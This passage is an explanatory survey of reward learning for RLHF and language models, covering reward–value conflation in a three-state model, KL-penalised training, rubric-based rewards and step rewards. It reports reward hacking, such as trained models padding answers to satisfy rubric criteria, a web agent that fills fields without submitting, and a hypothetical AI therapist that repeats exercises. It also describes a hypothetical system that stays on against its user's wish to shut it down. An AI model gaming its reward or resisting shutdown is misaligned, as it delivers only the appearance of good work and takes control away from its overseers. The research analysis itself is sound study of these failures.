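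*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to reduce the mismatch by bringing people's answers into line with the preference model that the software assumes. It notes that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to use. It also describes contrastive preference learning, a regret-based method that learns a policy directly and so does not have to recalculate values.

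For chatbots, the two models can lead to the same program. The usual method treats a whole answer as one step and trains the chatbot to maximise the score of the current answer, ignoring scores from later turns. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since a conversation has many turns. If the scores are optimal advantages, choosing the highest-scoring answer at each turn is correct, because the advantage already takes later turns into account.

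All of this assumes that people judge by regret, but the delivery study suggests they do so only partly. Suppose a judge adds the full value of the last state to the reward (the bootstrapped return) but subtracts only half the value of the first state, which is close to the fitted weights. For single steps in the corridor, waiting in cell 9 then scores −1 + 19 − 9.5 = 8.5, and taking the prize scores 19 − 9.5 = 9.5. The prize still ranks first, but a robot that waits beside it earns 8.5 at every step. Including time after the end of the run would not help, because this judge rates waiting in cell 9 above a blank step. The weights come from three-step clips in one task, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the best policy is safe only if people subtract the full value of the starting state.

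## Three states in which a small error ruins the outcome

People mix the most value into a learned reward when they judge a clip by looking ahead and ignore where it began. Marklund and colleagues study this case in a model small enough to work out by hand, where even a small share of value in the reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

The model has three states. A robot usually spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε and takes the robot to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the goal, where the reward is M, but it must return to the common state one step later. It can stay in the common state or on the stepping stone indefinitely. The run never ends, and the person wants the highest average reward per time step.

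Marklund and colleagues distinguish instrumental goals, which people want as a means to something else, from terminal goals, which they want for their own sake. People's choices often don't reveal which kind of goal they are pursuing. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

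### A trip to the goal takes 17 steps

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and ε is 1/15. A robot that always tries to move spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. Its total reward over these 17 steps is 20 − 1 = 19, an average of 19/17, or about 1.12, per step. A robot that never leaves the common state averages 0, and one that waits on the stepping stone averages −1. Marklund and colleagues call this last outcome severe misalignment because no policy can do worse.

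Now let a proxy reward pay x on the stepping stone and be correct everywhere else. In 17 steps, waiting on the stepping stone earns 17x, while a trip to the goal earns 20 + x. Waiting wins once x exceeds 20/16, or 1.25. In general, it wins when

x > εM / (1 + ε)

If ε is 1/100, a trip takes 102 steps on average and the threshold falls to about 0.2, or 1% of the goal's reward. So a smaller error is enough when the goal is rarer. The error must also cancel the true reward of −1, so the total error needed is 2.25 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

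Understating the reward at the goal lowers the threshold further. If the proxy gives a reward of 3 at the goal instead of 20, a robot with ε = 1/15 prefers to wait once the stepping stone's reward exceeds 0.19. A small bonus on the stepping stone and an understated goal reward can therefore make the robot wait together, even when neither error would do so alone.

The run never ends, so the zero-point errors in the delivery study do not arise here. For the same reason, rescaling the reward and hiding the ends of games, as in the Atari experiments, would not remove this fault.

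### Mixing value into the reward

In an endless run without discounting, the total reward from any state can be infinite, so the model uses relative values. A state's relative value is the extra reward the robot can expect from starting there, compared with earning the best long-run average at every step. Only differences between states matter, so the common state can have a value of 0. At the goal, the robot receives 20 and returns to the common state in one step. Subtracting the average of 1.12 for that step gives the goal a value of about 18.9. The stepping stone is one step before the goal and has a reward of −1, so its value is 18.9 − 1 − 1.12, or about 16.8.

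Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At 1, the proxy is the value itself.

| | True reward | Proxy, β = 0.1 | Proxy, β = 0.2 | Value (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 16.8 |
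| Goal | 20 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| Average from trips to the goal | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 2.10 |
| Average from waiting on the stepping stone | −1 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 16.8 |

The robot still makes its trips at β = 0.1, but its behavior switches at about β = 0.13. At β = 0.2 it waits on the stepping stone permanently, even though the proxy reward is almost eight times as high at the goal.

The paper's first theorem is that any degree of conflation, however slight, leads to an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof compares the proxy earned by waiting with the proxy earned by trips, as in the last two rows of the table, and shows that waiting earns more whenever M exceeds 9/β² and ε is below β/3. For β = 0.1, this means a goal worth more than 900 and an ε below 1/30. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since with ε at exactly 1/30, a goal worth 17 is enough.

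However, what counts as "slight" depends heavily on ε and M. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the model with ε at 1/5 and 1/15 and M at 3 and 20. The table gives the thresholds for these four cases and for two with a rarer goal.

| ε | M | Best true average | Waiting wins if the stepping stone alone pays more than | Waiting wins if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
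| 1/5 | 20 | 2.71 | 3.33 | 0.29 |
| 1/15 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1/15 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 1/100 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1,000 | 9.79 | 9.90 | 0.01 |

If the goal is modest and easy to reach, the robot stops only when value makes up more than half of the proxy. With a more valuable goal, it takes a larger fixed bonus on the stepping stone to stop the robot but less conflation, because the stepping stone's value grows along with the goal's. When M is very large and ε is small, the largest share of value that doesn't stop the robot is close to ε.

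A geometric picture in the paper explains this sensitivity. Each policy divides the robot's time among the three states, and the average reward depends only on that division. The possible divisions form a triangle, with one corner for each of three policies: staying in the common state, waiting on the stepping stone and making trips. Whatever the reward, one of the corners is best. Even constant trips put the robot at the goal only one step in 17, so the corner for trips lies close to the edge that joins the other two. Shifting the reward slightly toward the stepping stone is therefore enough to make a different corner best.

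### How comparisons turn value into reward

The second theorem concerns the source of the conflation. A person compares two single-step clips that start in the same state and lead to different ones. If the person looks ahead, each clip's score is the reward in the starting state plus the value of the state it leads to. Both clips have the same starting reward, so it cancels, and the answer depends only on the difference in value between the two arrival states.

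The standard reward model adds its rewards for the starting state and the arrival state. The starting state's reward cancels in the comparison, so the model can match people's answers only if its rewards for the two arrival states differ by exactly as much as their values do. If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

In the three-state model, two questions are enough to determine the learned rewards. From the common state, a person almost always prefers reaching the stepping stone to staying put, because the values differ by 16.8. From the stepping stone, the person prefers reaching the goal to waiting only 89% of the time, because the values differ by 2.1. The learned rewards are therefore 0, 16.8 and 18.9. Every answer was sensible and the goal still ranks first, but its lead over the stepping stone has shrunk from 21 to 2.1.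 Under these rewards, waiting on the stepping stone earns eight times as much per step as making trips to the goal.

The third theorem combines the other two. A robot trained on such comparisons averages −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε at 1/15, M has to exceed only 1.08, and trips are worth making only if M exceeds 1. Even when half of all attempts to leave the common state succeed, a goal worth more than 2.33 is enough. Rarity therefore matters when the conflation is slight, but when the conflation is complete, the robot can fail even if the goal is easy to reach.

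The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and people who know the true value of every state. The robot would still wait if people made some mistakes. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the fitted gap between the common state and the stepping stone shrinks to about 2.9, and the goal is fitted at about 4.7. Waiting then earns 2.9 a step and trips earn 0.45. Clip length may matter more. In longer clips, the rewards inside the clip also affect the answers, so the standard method learns a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but have not proved it.

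### When conflation does harm

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. Some states have a high reward, but an agent cannot visit them often. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and an agent can visit them as often as it chooses.

The failure requires both that the robot cannot stay at the goal and that it can wait on the stepping stone. If the robot could stay at the goal, it would collect 20 at every step, and the goal would have by far the highest value as well as the highest reward. Even a proxy made entirely of value would then send the robot there and keep it there. If the robot could not wait on the stepping stone, and an attempt to stay returned it to the common state, its best plan without the goal would be to revisit the stepping stone about every 16 steps. Under the value-only proxy, this would earn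 about 1.05 a step, compared with 2.10 for trips to the goal, so the robot would go to the goal.

Rewarding the means can lead an agent along the route a person would take, as hypothesized, when the agent can remain at the goal or cannot linger on the way. Neither condition held for the Atari agent in Montezuma's Revenge, which could collect the key only once but could stand on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely.

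### Learning reward and value separately

If people add an estimate of the future to what they see, the software can do the same. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, keep the standard comparison formula but give each clip the score

sum of the rewards in the clip + V(last state)

Training fits a reward function and a value function V to people's choices. In the bootstrapped return, the reward of the last state counts as part of V. After training, engineers use the reward function and can ignore V.

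When two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both and cancels. For example, the robot might wait on the stepping stone for a step in one clip and arrive there from the common state in another. People prefer the second clip 73% of the time because the robot receives a reward of −1 in the first. Similarly, a step from the goal to the common state and a step spent waiting in the common state differ only by the reward of 20 that the robot receives at the goal. The learned rewards are then −1 for the stepping stone and 20 for the goal, however highly people value being on the stepping stone.

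Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses what the person wants over endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must imagine that all futures follow the same rules, and believe that the starting point doesn't affect long-run averages. Given enough comparisons, some pair of a reward function and a value function fits the person's preferences, and the reward function in any such pair expresses what the person wants.

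The proof does not require the imagined future to be realistic. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer clips in which the robot moves left. Software that is given the real layout and treats the person's answers as optimal advantages will infer a large reward at the left edge. The bootstrapped-return model attributes the preference to a high V at that edge and leaves the reward at the treasure.

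To test this, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the grid wrapped around. The two simulated people made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the Atari annotators' rate of 750 comparisons an hour, one person would need about 20 hours for this 25-cell grid.

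The researchers had made the task harder by excluding all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. Using only pairs with the same ending made learning faster, especially when the simulated people gave a lot of weight to the future. In the ordinary comparisons, multiplying the simulated people's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. These results suggest that collecting pairs with the same ending would be an inexpensive improvement, although someone has to find or construct them.

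The method also tolerates some errors about how people choose. If they ignore the future, V comes out as zero and the model reduces to the standard one. If they judge by optimal advantage, the learned reward is still safe as long as their beliefs about the environment are correct. The standard model does not tolerate people judging by bootstrapped return, because the reward it learns then depends on which pairs of clips they see.

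The participants in the delivery study looked ahead almost fully but also subtracted about half the value of the starting state. Bootstrapped return has no term for the starting state, but the model can still account for this subtraction through the learned reward. Subtracting half of V(first state) from a clip's score is the same as adding half the difference V(next state) − V(current state) to each step's reward and halving the V(last state) term. This is potential-based shaping, so it does not change the best policy, as long as the learned reward can depend on where a step leads. Marklund and Van Roy also suggest a more general model with a separate term for the starting state.

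Two studies support the idea that a reward model should account for people's beliefs. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that feedback can reflect what people believe about how an environment works, and that standard methods can mistake a misconception for a preference. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that beliefs about the agent's abilities matter too. In the three-state model, someone who thinks the robot will miss the goal would see little point in reaching the stepping stone. A fitted V can represent that belief, but a single V will not fit if the belief changes as the person watches the robot improve.

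Separating reward from value does not supply missing evidence about a rare goal. Van Roy (2025) describes further obstacles in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. The person may track things that the robot's state description omits, and complex tasks may need longer clips and more comparisons than people can reasonably provide.

### How far the result reaches

The failure depends partly on ranking policies by their long-run average reward. Most of the agents in earlier sections discounted later rewards instead, which gives more weight to the 20 a robot on the stepping stone can get in one step and less to the long wait that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a goal worth 20, waiting is better only if the stepping stone's reward is more than about 3.0 when ε is 1/15, or about 2.2 when ε is 1/100. This threshold never drops below (1 − γ)M, however rare the goal becomes, where γ is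 the discount factor and M is the goal's reward. That minimum is 2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to later rewards is therefore more easily misled, as Knox and Stone found with human trainers.

The definition of conflation is also strict, since it requires the same β in every state. Marklund and colleagues consider this too restrictive for real learned rewards and leave a looser definition to future work. The three-state result does not depend on this definition, because the threshold for x applies to any error on the stepping stone, whatever its cause. But the theorems cover only this one model, so for larger environments the two properties are an informed guess about where to look for problems.

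The paper's practical examples, all hypothetical, include an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient resists a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for increasingly long periods. A reward function learned from comparisons of therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI could earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The company could fix this behaviour once somebody noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the AI might then repeat another intermediate step instead.

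The example fits both properties, but it assumes the AI was trained to maximise reward over a whole course of treatment. A chatbot trained to maximise the score of its current answer gets no extra reward for keeping a patient in therapy. If it also weights progress appropriately, conflation might help it choose sensible next steps.

The other example concerns an AI system whose user wants it to shut down. Steps toward shutdown have a high value, so a conflated reward would also be high for them, and the system could stay on to keep taking them. This differs from the usual argument that an AI would resist shutdown because it must be running to achieve its other goals.

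In a later, more general paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguish a catastrophe from a merely disappointing result. They compare an agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world whose contents are arranged at random. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the first reference point, while a catastrophe takes the world much of the way to the second. In one simulated grid, the reference points are about 7.8 and 0, so a performance of 3.9 would be halfway from the first to the second. The three-state model doesn't specify what would happen without the robot, so its average of −1 can't be placed on this scale. Marklund describes the paper as the first of three or four on the conditions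 under which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward to be safe for a very capable agent. The result applies to any fixed reward for outcomes, whether or not it mixes in value. The minimum grows as particular outcomes become harder to bring about, because the proxy then has to rank many alternatives correctly. For example, if optimising an arbitrary reward scores 0.01, a safe result is 0.5, and the agent can bring about any given outcome with a probability of at most one in a million, the proxy needs at least about 2.3 million bits. Collecting that much information would take thousands of hours at the few hundred bits an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for human comparisons.

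The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. Human preferences are much more regular, and reward models rely on that regularity, so the real requirement could be far lower. Neither of the 2026 papers extends the conflation theorem to other environments.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves that, under a mild condition, limiting how strongly an agent optimises an imperfect reward can produce better results than acting without any information. The three-state model shows why weaker optimisation can help. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between moving and staying takes 33 steps per trip on average and earns 18, or 0.55 a step. This is half as good as the best policy but much better than the −1 earned by a perfect optimiser of the conflated reward. Developers of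 language models similarly limit optimisation when they stop training early or keep the model close to its original behaviour. Such limits also hold back a system whose reward is correct, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward from human feedback while the agent acts. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

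## Language models whose reward cannot rank the best answers

Developers keep a language model close to its original behaviour by building that limit into the training objective. They start with a model that already answers questions reasonably well and adjust it to increase

average reward − β × drift

The drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the starting model. To calculate it, we divide each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the trained model produces. If training has changed nothing, the drift is zero. The number β sets the penalty per unit of drift, so a small β permits large changes.

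### How scores reshape a model

This objective has an exact solution, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, take as their starting point. For an answer with score r,

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line of algebra. For any model, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between that model and the solution. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so every other model does worse. (The formula also covers robots trained with such a penalty.)

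Suppose a starting model gives a poor answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time.

| | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| After training, β = 1 | 85.2% | 12.7% | 2.1% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| After training, β = 0.1, excellent answer also scored 0.6 | 14.2% | 77.3% | 8.6% |

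At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. In the last row, the reward model gives the excellent answer the same score as the good one. Training makes both more common, but the excellent answer remains one ninth as common as the good one. Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument receive the same score.

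### Errors among the top scores

Zhang and colleagues use the formula to work out which errors in a reward model do the most damage. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The proxy reward depends only on the true reward, so equally good answers get equal scores.
- The true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the starting model's answers. A true reward of 0.9 then means that an answer is better than 90% of them.
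- The proxy scores are spread just as evenly. The reward model may put answers in the wrong order, but it cannot bunch them together.

Under these assumptions, the drift depends only on β, however badly the reward model orders the answers:

drift = [(1/β − 1) e^(1/β) + 1] / (e^(1/β) − 1) − log β − log(e^(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1 this is about 1.3. The quality of the result does depend on the order. If g(u) is the true reward of the answers with proxy score u, then

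average true reward = ∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor e^(u/β) gives the highest proxy scores most of the weight. At β = 0.1, about 63% of the trained model's probability lies in the top tenth by proxy score and another 23% in the next tenth. The whole bottom half gets less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models that put part of the scale in reverse order. The average true reward was 0.5 before training, and their formula gives the following averages after training.

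| Proxy reward | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Bottom half reversed | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Top half reversed | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Top tenth reversed | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Top tenth correct, the rest reversed | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.1, reversing the ranking of the top tenth of answers does about 8,100 times as much harm as reversing that of the bottom tenth. When the top tenth is reversed, the average true reward first rises as β shrinks and then falls, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the high-reward answers, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide training well. They find that ranking the top 40% correctly is already close to optimal.

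The table also shows that confusing excellent answers with each other does fairly little harm. Reversing the whole top tenth at β = 0.1 lowers the average only from 0.90 to 0.89. Giving bad answers top scores is much worse. If the reward model swaps the best 1% of answers with the worst 1%, the average drops to 0.81. The formula gives weight to answers with high proxy scores, whether or not they are good, so a reward model must also keep bad answers from getting top scores.

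The theorem's assumptions exclude two common faults: tied scores and a preference for something other than quality, such as length. Ties violate the assumption that scores are evenly spread, so they require the general formula, as in the last row of the earlier table. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Such a judge can give different scores to two equally good answers, and can give the top score to a long, mediocre one.

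### Why excellent answers are scarce in the data

Random pairs of answers rarely include the best ones, just as random pairs of Atari clips rarely showed the goal. Suppose an excellent answer is one in the top 1% of the starting model's answers. About 2% of pairs then contain exactly one excellent answer, and the reward model can learn from these that excellent answers beat ordinary ones. But only one pair in 10,000 contains two excellent answers. A set of 5,000 pairs will probably have one such pair or none, so the reward model has almost no evidence about which of two excellent answers is better.

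A stronger model can supply more examples of excellent answers, but a reward model trained on them may learn the wrong features. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on comparisons of answers to health questions, then used each reward model to train a language model. When the compared answers came from the starting model, the trained model won 26.8% of its comparisons with a fixed opponent. When they came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 22.4%. Combining both sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, stayed at 0.30. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra data taught the reward model superficial features that please a judge. They note that other projects have trained successfully on stronger models' answers, using up to 20 million examples.

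### Comparing excellent answers to refine a rubric

One proposed fix scores answers with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because a rubric lists what counts, it should be less sensitive to the style of whichever model wrote the example answers.

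An initial rubric often cannot distinguish between two excellent answers. To refine it, Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the rubric and two answers, and ask it to write new or sharper criteria based on how the answers differ. In the repeated version, they score a pool of answers with the current rubric, use the top two to refine it, and score the pool again, so each round compares the best answers found so far.

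In one example, the prompt describes a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each gets 18 of 20 points. Only one says the patient needs an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. The refined rubric includes the scan among its criteria, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. At β = 0.1, the original tie would leave the answers' relative odds unchanged, while the new gap would multiply them by about three in favor of the better answer.

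Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on general, health and finance prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative. It also shows the trained model's scores on HealthBench and on the finance part of PRBench, a test with expert-written criteria. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "excellent" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses 16 leading models.

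| Training | General, selected prompts | General, LMArena prompts | Health | HealthBench | Finance | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
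| Refined on 1 excellent pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined on 4 excellent pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Refined on 4 excellent, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

Pairs of excellent answers helped more than pairs of good ones in every column of the table. In longer training runs on health and finance, models trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Repeated refinement on diverse answers made the decline start much later but did not prevent it. The table has no row for four pairs of good answers, so it cannot show how much of the gain from repeated refinement depends on the answers being excellent.

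GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and served as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both roles so that disagreements between writer and judge would not confound the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences to the trained model, and are weak evidence of what people would prefer. HealthBench and PRBench provide more independent evidence, and the gains there are smaller.

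Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better. For pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubric to 49.2% with the rubric refined on four excellent pairs. For pairs from the weaker starting model, it rose from 66.2% to 68.9%. Refinement therefore helped most among the better answers, as intended. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% does not mean that the rubrics did worse than chance. The rubrics refined on diverse pairs produced the best trained models but agreed with GPT-4.1 only 47.9% of the time on the better answers, so this measure does not fully explain the results.

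### What happens when a model trains on rubrics for longer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained models with either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading language models recheck the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. On medical prompts, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A third of all wrongly credited criteria asked for two things when the answer supplied only one.

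A better grader cannot make up for what the rubric omits. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before training on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria about whether an answer states something. Training made the answers more complete, but also more long-winded and less accurate.

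This is a kind of over-specification, since the rubrics reward the visible parts of a good answer. It also raises a doubt about refining rubrics by comparing answers. In the medical example, the new criterion is whether the answer mentions a scan, and a model can satisfy many criteria like this by mentioning everything. Comparing pairs of excellent answers is unlikely to reveal that problem, because neither answer has it.

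Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Without this change, the training judge's score on medical prompts rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and then fell. Leaving out criteria raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 percentage points. On science prompts, however, the stronger judge's score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

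### An accurate reward can be too flat

The exponential formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but not how long that would take. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can make training extremely slow.

They distinguish two properties. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for the answers that the language model currently gives:

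reward variance = ½ × average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)²

where both answers are random draws from the model. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, while variance ignores whether the order is right. A perfectly accurate reward model could give 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 to the three answers a language model usually writes, and reserve large differences for answers it almost never writes.

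Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the increase, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. It holds because low variance makes the objective nearly flat around the starting model, and the slope cannot quickly become steep during training.

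The second theorem shows that, for any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The fast reward singles out one very good answer and may rank nearly everything else wrongly. A third theorem shows that the best reward model for one language model can be a poor one for another, because the two language models tend to give different answers. The proofs assume very small training steps and exact knowledge of the slope. The last two theorems also assume that every possible answer has its own adjustable number, which is not true of real language models.

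Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used a high-quality reward model in place of the true reward, and trained five other reward models on its judgments of different mixtures of answers from Pythia and other models. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100.

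| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the flat but accurate reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward signals, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow.

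High variance does not make up for an inaccurate reward model. In a second experiment with published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every language model tested. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Even in the first experiment, long training on a learned reward made the true reward level off earlier and could eventually make it fall.

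Refined rubrics may help partly by increasing the variance of rewards. When two excellent answers tie at 18 out of 20, the reward favors neither until a new criterion separates their scores. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so their figures do not show how often refinement corrected a wrong order rather than only breaking a tie.

### One correct answer in 1,000 tries

Suppose a language model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 1,000 tries, and a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This reward is perfectly accurate, but its variance is only 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time. By the first theorem, the minimum training time is about six times longer for the harder problem, all else being equal.

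Practical training can do much worse than this minimum because it relies on samples. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. The method adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

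Zhang and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt. With that group size, the chance of at least one correct answer to the hard problem is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. On average, the model would need about 63 groups to produce a correct answer. The group containing it would give a strong signal, with an advantage of 3.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others.

In the exponential formula with β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 22,000, so the ideal trained model would solve the same problem 96% of the time. But training rarely provides any information about how to reach that ideal.

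Now suppose the solution has five steps, and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. It gets all five right about once in 1,000 tries. If a grader could also score the first step, 99% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect first steps, so the model could start learning immediately.

### Rewarding the result or each step

An outcome reward gives a single score to a whole answer or run, while a step reward, also called a process reward, scores each part. *VeriGate* (2026) summarises the trade-off: outcome rewards are reliable when the checker is trustworthy but do not show which steps were useful, while step rewards show this but usually come from a learned model that can be biased. Step rewards are also a form of reward shaping, so they can change which behaviour scores best unless they have the potential-based form.

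*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a web agent that was rewarded for each step separately and kept filling in fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding the steps only when the whole task succeeds prevents this, but it makes the reward sparse again, so an agent whose early attempts all fail receives none. The guide recommends checking progress from the actual state of the page and waiting until the agent sometimes succeeds before making the step rewards depend strictly on success.

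Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured a similar failure. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model that can also process images, on four kinds of film trailer editing task: choosing shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and making a final edit with sound and transitions. The outcome reward scored the finished work. For the step reward, a second language model judged every turn the agent took, such as inspecting a frame or running an editing tool.

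In one version, the step reward kept the same weight for all 50 training updates. In another, the researchers reduced its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. They tested each trained model on 81 tasks from films it had not seen.

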